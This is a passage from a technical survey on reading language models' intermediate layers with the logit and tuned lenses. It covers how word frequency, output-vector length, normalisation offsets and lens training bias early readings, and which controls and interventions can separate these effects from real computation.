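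Word class also affects whether a word becomes readable in English before a model writes it in another language. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the plain lens's readings. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but determiners and prepositions rarely did in Aya-23-35B and Llama-3.1-70B. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not.

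The rates differed widely between models. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which had the most multilingual training of the four. Some apparent matches in Dutch or French may be accidental, because the lens can't distinguish between languages when a word is spelled the same in both, such as "water" in Dutch and English.

This detour could widen the gap between function words and content words in languages other than English, because content words would need extra layers to reach their final form. It can't explain the gap Gupta and colleagues found, because their text was in English.

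The intermediate language also depends on the training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compares models trained mostly on English, English-based models trained further in a second language, and models trained from scratch on mostly non-English text. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work that found Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese in their middle layers, depending on the output language.

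Gurgurov and colleagues found a similar detour between writing systems. They asked models to transliterate Malayalam words, or write them in another script without translating them. When Llama-2-13B wrote the Malayalam word for tiger, "kaduva", in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the plain lens showed the Latin-letter pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters.

To see how common this was, Gurgurov and colleagues counted the steps at which a Latin-letter piece of the target word had a probability above 10%, using about 130 words for each target script. Such pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five scripts (Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek). The pattern held in Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and in two Aya Expanse models. The count doesn't show when the Latin form first becomes available, because it covers only the last ten layers,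 where the lens had given legible pieces in earlier examples. They treat the readings as evidence of what the lens can decode, not as proof that the model uses the Latin form as a step towards its output.

The tokenizer affects what such a test can show. Llama-2 represents each Devanagari character as one token, whereas Llama-3 splits it into smaller pieces that mean nothing on their own. With Llama-3, the Latin form may look readable earlier partly because its tokens are recognisable pieces of a word, while the first token of the native form is only a fragment of a character.

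## How a word can rank high without being computed

After Pythia-6.9B's first layer, the top-ranked token is one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, but Gupta and colleagues report that only 33% of the model's final predictions are that common. The model therefore replaces a very common token with a rarer one at 42% or more of positions. It keeps about a fifth of the common first guesses. These make up roughly 15% of all positions, and nearly half of the positions where the final prediction is one of those ten tokens. They all count as readable at rank 1 after a single layer, whether the first layer ranked them first because of the text or would do so in almost any text.

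### Splitting a logit in two

Let n(l, x) be the normalised state at layer l in text x, and u(v) the output vector of token v. The lens computes

logit(v) = u(v) · n(l, x)

Now average the normalised states at layer l over many texts and call the result m(l). Each text's state differs from this average by some deviation d(l, x), so n(l, x) = m(l) + d(l, x) and

logit(v) = u(v) · m(l) + u(v) · d(l, x)

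The part with m(l) is the context-free score, which is the same for every text. The part with d(l, x) is the context-dependent score, which averages to zero over the texts for every token. The split is exact, but both scores depend on which texts are used for the average. A collection of recipes would give "add" a higher context-free score than a collection of court rulings would.

Suppose "the" has a context-free score of 6 at some layer and no other token has more than 3. Another token can overtake "the" only if the text shifts the difference between them by more than 3. If no text shifts it by more than 2 at that layer, "the" ranks first every time. That includes the texts where the model finally predicts "the", so a researcher who looks only at those texts will find it readable at that layer.

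### Two sentences with the same first state

The toy model has no normalisation, so the split applies directly to its states. Sentence A, "Today is a sunny", has the states (1, 0.2), (1, 0.8) and (0.6, 1.6), and the model predicts "day". Sentence B, "Whenever it is sunny", now has the states (1, 0.2), (1, 0.3) and (1.4, 0.3), which replace the values used earlier for the tuned lens. The final logits in B are 2.8 for "the", 1.15 for "day" and 0.85 for "dog", so the model predicts "the".

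In sentence B, "the" ranks first after every layer. Its first and last crossings are both at layer 1, so a stricter crossing rule would give the same layer. Yet the state after layer 1 is identical in the two sentences, so it can't contain anything that tells them apart. Someone reading that layer would predict "the" for both sentences and be right about only one of them.

With the average taken over just these two sentences, the split for sentence B looks like this:

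| After layer | Context-free score of "the" | Context-free score of "day" | Context-dependent score of "the" | Context-dependent score of "day" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 3 (final) | 2.0 | 1.93 | +0.8 | −0.78 |

In sentence A, the context-dependent scores have the opposite signs. After layer 1, the lead of "the" over "day" is entirely context-free. After layer 2, about two thirds of the lead is context-free, and the rest comes from the text, which has lowered the score of "day". By the end, nearly all of the lead comes from the text.

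If we rank the words by their context-dependent scores alone, all three tie after layer 1. After layer 2, "the" ranks first in sentence B and "day" ranks first in sentence A. Compared with the plain lens, "the" becomes readable one layer later and "day" one layer earlier, so the gap between the function word and the noun disappears. These numbers are invented, so the example shows only that a context-free score could produce such a gap.

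### The length of the output vector

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A long output vector can therefore score higher than a shorter one that is better aligned with the state. In the toy model, the state (1, 1) points in the same direction as the output vector of "dog", (0.5, 0.5). But "dog" scores only 1, while "the" and "day" both score 2 because their vectors are longer.

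In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found that longer output vectors in GPT-2 Small tend to belong to rarer tokens. Many of the longest belong to "glitch tokens", strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that hardly ever occur in the training text, so training has barely adjusted their vectors.

The longer a token's output vector, the further its score can move up or down. The learned offset in GPT-2 Small's final normalisation points somewhat away from the typical output vector, with an average cosine of −0.225, so it lowers the scores of most tokens and tends to lower those with long vectors most. Together, length and offset lower the scores of rare tokens in every text. But a rare token could still rank first if an early state happens to point towards its long vector, which might explain some of the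 nonsense in early layers, such as "Garland" in nostalgebraist's grid.

### A direction that tracks frequency

Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, derive a link between the context-free score and how often a model predicts a word. The log probability of a token is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for all tokens in that text. Averaging over texts at the last layer L gives

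average of log P(v | x) = u(v) · m(L) − B

where B is the same for every token. They then treat the average of the logs as the log of the average probability. If that holds, a word's context-free score at the last layer is the log of its average predicted probability plus a constant. Words that the model predicts often must then have output vectors that lean towards the average final state.

The approximation works best for words whose probability changes little from text to text. Suppose "Lincoln" has a probability of 0.9 in one text out of 1,000 and one in a million in the others. Its average probability is about 0.0009, but averaging the logs gives about one in a million, which is too low by a factor of almost 900.

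To test the link, Cho and colleagues ran four models on 8,192 samples of Wikipedia text and fitted the log of each token's average probability as a linear function of its output vector. The fit explained 89% of the variation in GPT-2 and GPT2-XL, 86% in Pythia-2.8B and 88% in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. With random vectors, it explained almost nothing. Because the fit could use any direction, it shows that some direction in the output vectors tracks average probability, but not that this direction is the average state.

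They also edited the output vectors of ten random tokens along the fitted direction, aiming to raise or lower each token's average probability by a chosen factor of up to 20. In GPT-2, the resulting probability was typically off target by a factor of 1.2, compared with 3 without the edit. The error was a factor of 1.4 in GPT-J and 1.9 in GPT2-XL. A fixed edit can have such a predictable effect only if the final states have a fairly steady component along that direction.

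Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, traced much of this steady component to a few entries of the state. They gave eight models 50,000 Wikipedia passages and looked for entries of the last layer's state that had extreme values in at least half of the passages. Pythia-12B has 36 such entries out of 5,120. When the researchers set all the other entries to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 passages and used only 195 different tokens, down from 7,504. When they removed only the 36, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3% and the model's predictions became more varied.

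The 36 entries raise the logit of "the" even where "the" would be wrong. When Pythia-12B predicts "States", they still add about 5 to the logit of "the", which makes it about 150 times more probable relative to a token without such a bonus. "States" still ranks first because the other entries give it an even larger advantage. Macocco and colleagues compare the effect to a constant term. They found it in five of the eight models, but not in OPT-13B, Gemma-9B or Stable-12B.

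This is good evidence for a context-free score at the output, but it doesn't automatically apply to earlier layers. The lens uses the same output vectors at every layer, so it will rank common words high for any state that points partly along the frequency direction. However, most of the entries that are extreme in the last layer are not extreme in earlier layers. In a model like Pythia-12B, the plain lens may therefore leave out much of this bonus in the middle layers and rank common words too low there.

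### The offset in LayerNorm

The plain lens includes LayerNorm's learned offset β, so it gives each token v a fixed bonus of u(v) · β at every layer, whatever the text. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that this bonus rises with word frequency in GPT-2 Small, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

They then removed the offset and measured the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies in its training text:

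| Model | With the offset | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

In the small model, removing the offset makes rare words much too likely. In the two largest, removing it has little effect, so those models must account for word frequency mostly in some other way. The offset therefore probably doesn't explain the function words that Gupta and colleagues found in the early layers of GPT2-XL.

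A normalisation offset can't explain the high ranks of common words in Llama models, which use RMSNorm and so have no offset. Four of the five models in which Macocco and colleagues found the bonus for common words, including Llama3-8B, use RMSNorm, so a model can favour common words in every text without an offset. In Pythia-12B, which does have an offset, the bonus seems to come from several sources at once. Of the 39 unusually large entries in its offset, 20 coincide with the 36 entries that favour common words, and the last feed-forward block also contributes to many of the same entries.

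### The tuned lens's offset

If later layers tend to raise the scores of common words, the vector b(l) that Belrose and colleagues trained for each layer of the tuned lens will raise them too.

In the extreme case where a layer's state contains no information about the next word, the lens can do no better than give the same prediction everywhere. The fixed prediction with the lowest average KL divergence is the average of the model's final predictions. For sentences A and B, that average is 45% for "the", 42% for "day" and 12% for "dog". A lens that gave these probabilities would rank "the" first in both sentences, although the model predicts it in only one.

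This lens would score zero on Belrose and colleagues' bias measure, because its average prediction matches the model's. A low bias therefore doesn't rule out a strong preference for some words regardless of context. The example also suggests why common words rank first so much more often after Pythia's first layer than at the end. Those figures come from the tuned lens, and a predictor with little information can give "the" the right probability on average and still rank it first far too often.

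Some of this preference for common words may come from the tuned lens's bias term, b, rather than from the model's state. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, b accounted for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage at early layers. When b raises a common word to the top, the word's early rank partly reflects what later layers usually add.

### Shared input and output vectors

GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. If we ignore normalisation and position, the logit of the current token c therefore includes u(c) · u(c), the squared length of its vector u(c). Unless a layer cancels this term, the current token starts with an advantage, and so do tokens with similar vectors.

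The current token's advantage depends on the length of its vector. If the toy model used the same vectors for input and output, "day" as the current token would give "day" a logit of 2.5 and the other two words logits of 1. With "dog" as the current token, "dog" would rank last with a logit of 0.5, while the other two words would each have a logit of 1.

Unlike the other problems, sharing vectors has an effect that changes with the current token. This effect falls mostly in the context-dependent score, so subtracting the context-free score won't remove it. A high context-dependent score shows only that something about the text raised the word's score, possibly just the identity of the last token. Macocco and colleagues list OPT-13B and Gemma-9B as models with shared vectors, and Pythia-12B and Llama3-8B as models with separate ones, so sharing is unlikely to explain the early "the" in Llama3-8B.

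### A frequency guess can be a sensible prediction

So far, the context-free score has looked like a nuisance that hides the model's real computation. But a good predictor should have one. By Bayes' rule,

log P(v | text) = log P(v) + log P(text | v) − log P(text)

The last term is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The other two are the word's general frequency and the evidence from this text, which correspond roughly to the context-free and context-dependent scores. When there is hardly any evidence, the most common words should rank first. In the data of Macocco and colleagues, "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the actual next tokens, so always guessing one of them would usually be wrong but far more accurate than guessing at random. Gupta and colleagues give this explanation for Pythia's early guesses.

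The model also learns the geometry that produces these guesses. Before training, nothing makes a middle layer's state line up with the output vector of "the". Cho and colleagues found that the output vectors of Pythia models already track word frequency very early in training, before most of the weights have moved far towards their final values. In the test of Macocco and colleagues, Pythia-12B predicted only 667 different tokens after 500 training steps and overused words such as "the", "that" and "of". It had one extreme entry then and 38 by step 4,000, though only 11 of those are among the final 36. Removing the extreme entries reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points at step 4,000 and by 3.3 points at step 16,000. So the model learned to guess common words first and later came to depend on a few entries for much of that guessing.

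Geometry and computation are therefore compatible explanations for the model as a whole. A layer that adds the same push towards common words in every text is useful, and later layers may correct that push instead of starting from nothing. But the push is a poor reason to say that the model had worked out "the" for sentence B after layer 1, since sentence A received exactly the same push.

### What each explanation predicts

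An early "the" could come from a fixed preference, from the current token or from the wider text. These explanations make different predictions about the rank of "the" at an early layer:

| Comparison | Fixed preference | Guess from the current token | Computed from the wider text |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "of" and after "the" | High in both | High after "of", low after "the" | High after "of", low after "the" |
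| Two texts with the same last token, only one of which leads to "the" | Same rank | Same rank | Higher in the text that leads to "the" |
| After subtracting the context-free score | Loses its early lead | Stays high after "of" | Stays high where the text calls for it |

The first comparison works because "the" almost never follows itself in English. If "the" still ranks first after "the", the layer or the lens is not using even the preceding token. The second comparison is the toy example with sentences A and B, where the state after layer 1 gives "the" the same rank in both.

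The explanations also make different predictions about which words become readable early. If a fixed preference for frequent tokens causes the early readings, very common nouns should become readable early and rarer determiners, such as "every", should not. If the current token causes them, "Lincoln" should become readable early after "Abraham" and late elsewhere, regardless of its frequency. If predicting function words really requires less context, they should still become readable earlier than nouns that are equally common and equally predictable from the previous token. If the preference comes from the lens, removing b or the LayerNorm offset should change the layer at which words become readable.

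More than one of these explanations can apply to the same word. "The" might rank first after layer 1 by default, after layer 3 because the current token is "of", and only from layer 12 because of the rest of the sentence. Its rank would be 1 throughout, so the first crossing would reflect only the default. To find the layers where the other two explanations begin to apply, a researcher would need to run other texts, including some that end in the same token but lead to a different word.

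## Controls for the readout's own preferences

Gupta and colleagues report that after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top prediction is one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time. They also report that under the plain lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers. Because these results differ, at least one of the lenses must be adding its own bias.

### Two lenses, opposite guesses

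The researchers counted how often each token appears in English Wikipedia, using each model's own tokenizer, and divided the vocabulary into four frequency buckets to sort the guesses.

| Frequency rank of the token | Share of Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 23–25% |
| 11 to 100 | 16–20% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 16–21% |
| Above 1,000 | 35–40% |

Under the tuned lens, tokens from the rarest bucket rank first for about 10% of prefixes in the early layers. By the last layer, their share is about four times as high, while the share of the ten most frequent tokens has fallen to 33%. When the first layer's guess is one of those ten tokens, the model later replaces it almost 80% of the time. For all early guesses, the paper gives the replacement rate as more than 80% in one place and 60% to 80% in another.

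Even the final 33% is higher than these ten tokens' 23–25% share of the text. This is probably because a model that divides its probability between "the" and a hundred different nouns can rank "the" first with a probability of only 5%. Looking only at the top-ranked token therefore favours common words at every layer, and more so at layers with less information about the text.

Gupta and colleagues trust the tuned lens here and attribute the plain lens's rare tokens to its failure to decode early states. They add that the rarest bucket is the largest. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token drawn at random would fall in that bucket 98% of the time, so a lens that produced pure noise would also give mostly rare tokens. This is a good reason to distrust the plain lens in early layers, but it doesn't show that the tuned lens's common words come from the state, and the researchers ran two checks to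 test whether they do.

### Why matching averages prove little

For the first check, Gupta and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many prefixes and compared the averages at four intermediate layers with those at the last layer. The tuned lens matched the last layer's averages, while the plain lens gave common tokens far too little probability in the early layers. They conclude that the tuned lens doesn't place extra probability on common tokens.

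However, a lens trained in this way would tend to pass the check whatever the state contained. Suppose that a lens computes some score s(v, x) for token v in text x and adds a freely adjustable offset c(v) for each token:

q(v | x) = exp( s(v, x) + c(v) ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Training minimises the average KL divergence from the model's final prediction p. With natural logarithms, the part of the divergence that depends on the offsets is

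log Z(x) − sum over all tokens v of p(v | x) · c(v)

If we raise c(v) slightly, the first term rises at the rate q(v | x) and the second lowers the total at the rate p(v | x). The slope for one text is therefore q(v | x) − p(v | x). At the minimum, the slope averaged over all training texts is zero, so for every token

average of q(v | x) = average of p(v | x)

The averages would match whether the scores s(v, x) came from an informative state, from random numbers or from a state that is the same in every text, because the scores drop out of the derivation. This is an inference from the training objective, and Gupta and colleagues don't discuss it.

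The tuned lens only approximates this case. It has one offset vector b(l) per layer, with about 4,000 entries in Pythia-6.9B, and not a separate offset for each of some 50,000 tokens. If we ignore the normalisation, adding b(l) to the state raises the logit of v by u(v) · b(l), and at the minimum

sum over all tokens v of ( average q(v) − average p(v) ) · u(v) = 0

This fixes only about 4,000 combinations of the averages. Belrose and colleagues also applied a small weight decay and stopped training after 250 steps, so their lenses may not reach the exact minimum. Gupta and colleagues used these ready-made lenses on Wikipedia text, which is only part of the text such lenses are trained on.

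But frequency is probably one of the combinations that the training does fix. Cho and colleagues found that a linear function of a token's output vector predicts the log of its average probability fairly well. Under the condition above, the lens therefore has to spread its probability over tokens that are about as common, on average, as the ones the model predicts. The check measures nearly the same thing, so passing the check is weak evidence about the state.

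The check also tests probabilities, but the disputed result is about which token ranks first. A lens that gave the model's average prediction for every text would match the averages perfectly, yet it would always rank the same common token first. All of its guesses would fall in the top-ten bucket, compared with 33% for the finished model. After Pythia's first layer, the tuned lens puts 75% of its guesses in that bucket. We'd expect a figure between 33% and 100% if the first layer's state held a little information about the next word.

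### Retraining the lens with less weight on "the"

Gupta and colleagues considered that frequent tokens may dominate the KL divergence, so that the lens learns to translate only those. They point out that the lens for every layer has the same training objective. If training caused the lens to favor frequent tokens, these tokens should dominate its guesses in every layer, but they do so only in the early layers.

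However, the same objective would produce common guesses at early layers and rarer ones at later layers, because its effect depends on how much information the state contains about the next word. When there is little, the lens does best by staying close to the average prediction, and with more information it can predict more specific words. The difference between layers therefore shows that a linear readout can get less information from early states, but not that those states point towards "the".

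For a stronger test, the researchers trained new lenses, giving the token "the" a thousandth of its usual weight in the loss. "The" was the second most frequent guess in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B with the normal lens, and it was still second with the new one.

"The" makes up 4–5% of the text, so cutting its training weight to a thousandth makes it count like a token that occurs once in 20,000 to 25,000 positions. An average token in the 101–1,000 frequency bucket occurs about once in 5,000. If a token's early rank depended only on its own weight in training, "the" should have fallen behind hundreds of other tokens. It did not, which rules out this simple version of the objection.

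A less direct version remains possible. The other nine tokens in the top-ten bucket make up about four fifths of its occurrences, and they kept their full weight. If the output vectors of common tokens share a direction, training on "of" and "and" will push b(l) along it. For example, if "of", "and" and "the" all have a component of 1 in that direction and training moves b(l) by 3 along it, all three logits rise by 3, even if no example of "the" contributed. This too is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it on these lenses.

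How much the retraining shows also depends on what the researchers reduced, and their description fits two procedures. They may have reduced the weight of positions where "the" is the right prediction. The lens would then still learn about "the" from other positions, where the model's final distribution gives it some probability. Or they may have reduced the term for "the" in the sum at every position. The ideal lens would then give "the" roughly a thousandth of its proper probability, since the loss would hardly penalise underestimating it. If "the" still came second in that case, that would be much better evidence that the early states favour it.

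Cutting the weight of the hundred most frequent tokens together would test the indirect version. Another test would be to train a lens with the offset b(l) but no matrix A(l), like the intermediate version that Belrose and colleagues describe as a step toward the tuned lens. If this lens also gave top-ten tokens 75% of the time after the first layer, we'd know that adding the same constant for every text is enough to produce the result.

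### Subtracting each layer's average

A researcher can also leave the lens as it is and remove its standing preferences afterwards. This takes one extra pass over the saved logits:

corrected score(v, x) = logit(v, x) − average logit of v at the same layer over many texts

With the plain lens, this correction leaves the context-dependent score. With the tuned lens, it also removes what b(l) adds to a typical text's scores. This makes the two lenses more comparable, so if they still disagree about the early layers, standing preferences can't fully explain the disagreement.

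For the toy sentences A ("Today is a sunny", which leads to "day") and B ("Whenever it is sunny", which leads to "the"), the subtraction gives these scores after the second layer:

| Word | Logit in A | Logit in B | Average | Corrected in A | Corrected in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 | 0 |
| "day" | 1.700 | 0.950 | 1.325 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| "dog" | 0.900 | 0.650 | 0.775 | +0.125 | −0.125 |

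Every corrected score is zero after the first layer, so both words become readable at layer 2, compared with layers 3 and 1 under the plain lens. In sentence B, "the" has the highest score, at zero, because the text has lowered the other two words' scores, so the ranking still reflects the text.

When the baseline is the average of only two sentences, each sentence supplies half of its own baseline, so the corrected scores are always equal in size and opposite in sign. A real study needs thousands of texts of the same kind and should leave the text being examined out of the average.

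After the subtraction, the ranking at the last layer can differ from the model's own. If a text contains almost no evidence about the next word, the model may output "the" just because it is common. The corrected score of "the" is then close to zero, and any word that the text slightly favours will rank above it, so "the" never becomes readable. Dropping these cases from the average would be a mistake, because in them the model's output is itself a default guess.

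Adding the final layer's average back avoids this problem:

recentred score(v, x) = corrected score(v, x) + average final logit of v

At the last layer, this returns the model's own logits. In the toy model, the final averages are 2.000 for "the", 1.925 for "day" and 0.975 for "dog". After the first layer, both sentences have these same scores, so "the" leads. After the second layer, "day" leads in sentence A by 2.300 to 2.000, and "the" leads in sentence B by 2.000 to 1.550.

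| Readout | "the" in sentence B | "day" in sentence A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lens | layer 1 | layer 3 |
| Corrected score | layer 2 | layer 2 |
| Recentred score | layer 1 | layer 2 |

The function word is ahead of the noun again, although the only change is a constant added to each word's score. The recentred score resembles the tuned lens, whose training also pulls each layer's averages towards those of the last layer. Both estimate the best guess at this depth, which is a reasonable thing to measure, but the corrected score measures whether this text has begun to favour the word. Researchers who find "the" at layer 5 should say which of the two they measured.

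In a full vocabulary, the correction may also fill the top ranks with tokens that have long output vectors, because their scores vary most. Comparing each word's score with its own scores in other texts avoids this. For "day" in sentence A, we could measure the share of other texts in which the same layer gives "day" a lower log probability. If that share is 99%, sentence A has clearly raised the word's probability, whatever its rank. Log probabilities are better than logits for this comparison because adding the same constant to every logit in a text doesn't change the prediction.

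### Matching words on frequency

The subtraction removes a fixed advantage but not every effect of frequency. "The" appears in far more training contexts than most nouns, and the model may have learned to use the evidence for it in earlier layers. To find out whether being a function word matters in itself, a researcher has to compare function words with equally common content words.

The frequency buckets used by Gupta and colleagues show where nouns can be compared with function words of similar frequency. Determiners, prepositions and punctuation are mostly high-frequency tokens, as they note, so the top ten will contain hardly any nouns. Further down, especially between ranks 101 and 1,000, common nouns should overlap with the less common function words. A comparison within that range would leave out "the" and "of", but it would be much fairer.

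The frequencies should come from the model's own final predictions as well as the text, because the two counts can differ noticeably, as they do for Pythia's top ten tokens.

The words should also match on how well the preceding token predicts them, which Chang and Bergen measure as bigram surprisal. If determiners and nouns matched on both frequency and bigram surprisal still differed by about the 15 layers that separate them in the raw averages, word class would be a serious explanation. If the difference shrank to a layer or two, frequency and local predictability would account for most of it.

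### Putting the word in the wrong context

Shuffling takes less work than matching. The researcher keeps every early ranking but pairs it with the word the model finally predicts at another position. The pairing then carries no information about the text, so any remaining agreement comes from how often the layer guesses a word and how often the model predicts it.

In the earlier example, a layer ranked "the" first at 400 of 1,000 positions, including 40 of the 50 where it was the model's final prediction. Shuffling the layer's top-ranked words across positions would still leave 20 matches on average (5% of 400), so half of the 40 matches would be expected even without information about the text.

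The same reasoning gives a baseline for flip rates. If a layer guessed blindly, without using the text, the model would keep a guess of "the" exactly as often as it predicts "the" overall. Blind guesses could therefore survive no more often than the model makes its most frequent prediction. Suppose that prediction is "the", at 10% of all positions. Blind guesses would then survive at most 10% of the time. In Pythia-6.9B, about 20% of the first layer's top-ten guesses survive. If the 10% assumption holds, these guesses reflect something about the text, though it could be just the current token.

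*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses this type of control on image patches, which an adapter feeds into a language model. The researchers measured how often a lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the dog patches of six dog pictures, then subtracted how often it did so on the cat patches of six cat pictures. A lens that always ranked "dog" higher would get 100% on both and score zero.

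Under the plain lens, "dog" wrongly beat "cat" on the cat patches until about layer 45. The difference between how often "dog" won on dog patches and on cat patches was weak and unstable before about layer 50, and it dropped to zero near layer 25 and again around layers 41 to 43. Without the cat pictures, the plain lens would have seemed to detect dogs in layers where it mostly favoured the word "dog" regardless of the picture. The Jacobian lens distinguished the two animals from the first layer onward. But the test covers only twelve pictures and one pair of words, and the advantage didn't carry over to three Qwen models, where the plain lens gave the stronger signal in the late layers.

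For text, the equivalent is the share of positions leading to "the" where "the" ranks first, minus the same share for positions leading to something else. In the example with 1,000 positions, that is 40 of 50 (80%) minus 360 of 950 (38%), or 42 points. This difference could still come from the current token, unless all the texts in both groups end in the same token. Scrambling the earlier words of one text would also hold the last token fixed, but scrambled text is unlike anything in training and may produce unusual states, so other natural texts are safer.

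### Running a network that has learned nothing

Some patterns in the readings appear even when the model has never been trained. Lioubashevski and colleagues found one with the plain lens. They ran GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens from news articles and recorded the saturation layer of each of the five top-ranked tokens. On average, the tokens settled in order of rank, starting with the first. They interpret this as a series of separate tasks, in which the model determines one token and then moves on to the next.

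They then repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT2-XL with random weights. Its predictions are meaningless, but its top tokens also tended to settle in order, down to fourth place.

| Measure | Trained GPT2-XL | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between rank and settling order (from −1 to 1) | 0.187 | 0.082 |
| Positions where this agreement is above zero | 67% | 49% |
| Accuracy of a classifier that names the current "task" from the state | 91.4% | 86.1% |
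| Accuracy expected by chance | 20% | 33% |

The agreement measure is a strict form of Kendall's tau. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, taken over all pairs of settled tokens at a position. A value of 0.187 means that about 59% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.082 means about 54%. Both values look modest partly because two tokens that settle at the same layer count as a wrong pair. A random order would therefore score below zero, and both models scored significantly above chance.

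Lioubashevski and colleagues take the untrained result as a sign that ordered settling is intrinsic to this type of network. If so, the order alone can't be evidence that a model has learned to choose its words one after another. Only ordering stronger than the untrained model's could reflect learning. The classifier's accuracies are harder to compare, since it had to distinguish five tasks in the trained model and only three in the untrained one.

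Simple statistics may explain much of the order in which the ranks settle, although the paper doesn't test this. If the scores of 50,000 tokens are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the expected gap between the first and second is about twice the gap between the second and third, and about three times the gap between the third and fourth. Updates of equal size will therefore change the lower ranks more often. The top token can also be displaced only by a token below it, whereas the other ranks can change from above or below. So the top token would settle first even if no layer did anything like deciding on it.

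The timing can still be informative in a trained model. When GPT2-XL's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right 32.0% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, compared with 17.1% if it was still changing at the last layer. Easy contexts could produce both early settling and good second choices, so this difference doesn't establish separate tasks either. The researchers also injected states from one position into another, which tests their account more directly than the order of settling can.

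An untrained network can also predict some tokens more often than others. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed 2,000 random token sequences to a small untrained GPT-2 and recorded the top prediction for each. The most frequent prediction came up 58.5 times as often as it would in random draws. In a version with 1.2 billion parameters, one token ranked first for up to 10.2% of the sequences. The most frequent token changed when the network was given different random weights.

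The favourites arise because the states for unrelated texts become more alike with depth. Feed-forward blocks apply a function that treats positive and negative inputs differently, which gives their outputs a shared component. Attention then averages over positions, which cancels some of the differences but not the shared component. The average cosine similarity between the final states of different sequences was 0.46 in the full network, 0.25 with only feed-forward blocks, and practically zero with only attention. In 76 of 100 random networks, the favourite was the token with the highest logit for the average final state.

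A word can rank high in every text without the model having learned to prefer it, because even an untrained network can score some words higher regardless of context. These favourites depend on the network's random weights, not on word frequency, so they can't explain why the early favourites in Pythia are common words. The effect was far weaker in a small Llama-style network, where no token ranked first for more than 0.09% of the sequences. An untrained control should therefore have the same architecture as the model under study.

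A fully random network is a poor control for the output vectors, because it randomises those too. Chang and Bergen describe networks with random layers between trained input vectors and a trained output matrix. Their search for bigram subnetworks worked particularly well in these networks. A fitting procedure can apparently extract sensible next-word predictions from untrained layers when the vectors at both ends are trained.

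The tuned lens is also a fitting procedure, though a much more limited one. One could train it on the states of such a mixed network, using the fully trained model's predictions for the same text as the target. If "the" and "of" ranked first after the first layer as often as they do in Pythia, their early readability would require no learned layers. If they ranked first much less often, the difference would be a fair estimate of what Pythia's first layer contributes.

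## Testing whether later layers use the early word

Suppose "the" ranks first after layer 5 and passes every control: its rank depends on the text, equally common words rank lower, and an untrained network doesn't show the same pattern. We then know that the state after layer 5 favours "the" because of this text, but not whether the model outputs "the" because of that state. Later layers might compute the word again from other information, in which case the model would output it even without the early preference.

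A readout can only show that early rankings and final outputs tend to agree. In an intervention, the experimenter changes the state, so any difference in the output comes from that change.

### Two routes to the output

A change to a state can affect the output directly, because the running sum carries it to the end unless a later layer cancels it. For example, pushing a state towards the output vector of "day" will raise the final logit of "day" even if the push has no effect on later layers. A change can also affect the output indirectly, by altering what later layers add.

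In the toy model's sentence A, deleting the second layer's update lowers the final logit of "day" from 2.7 to 1.8 if the third layer's update stays the same. But suppose the third layer adds its update only when the state's second number is high. After the deletion it adds nothing, so the final state is (1, 0.2), the logit of "day" falls to 0.8, and "the" ranks first with 2.0. Of the total loss of 1.9, 0.9 comes directly from deleting the second layer's update and 1.0 from the third layer's missing update. Only the 1.0 is evidence that a later layer used what the second layer added.

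A researcher can separate the two routes in a real model by storing every later layer's update from the original run and adding those updates to the changed state. The result shows only the direct effect. Without this step, the output may have changed only because the running sum carried the edit to the end.

Interventions can also mislead by creating states that the model never produces in normal use. Researchers therefore often replace part of a state with values the model computed on another real text, instead of deleting it.

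### Removing the directions a lens relies on

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same parts of the state as the model does. To erase a direction v, they set the state's component along v to its average over the data. They then measured how much this changed the output of a function f, which could be the lens or the rest of the model:

influence of v = average over states of KL( f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased) )

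They searched for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased each of these directions from the model's states, at all text positions at once, and measured the effect on the model's final predictions.

At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model, so there was no sign that the lens had learned to rely on something that later layers ignore. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

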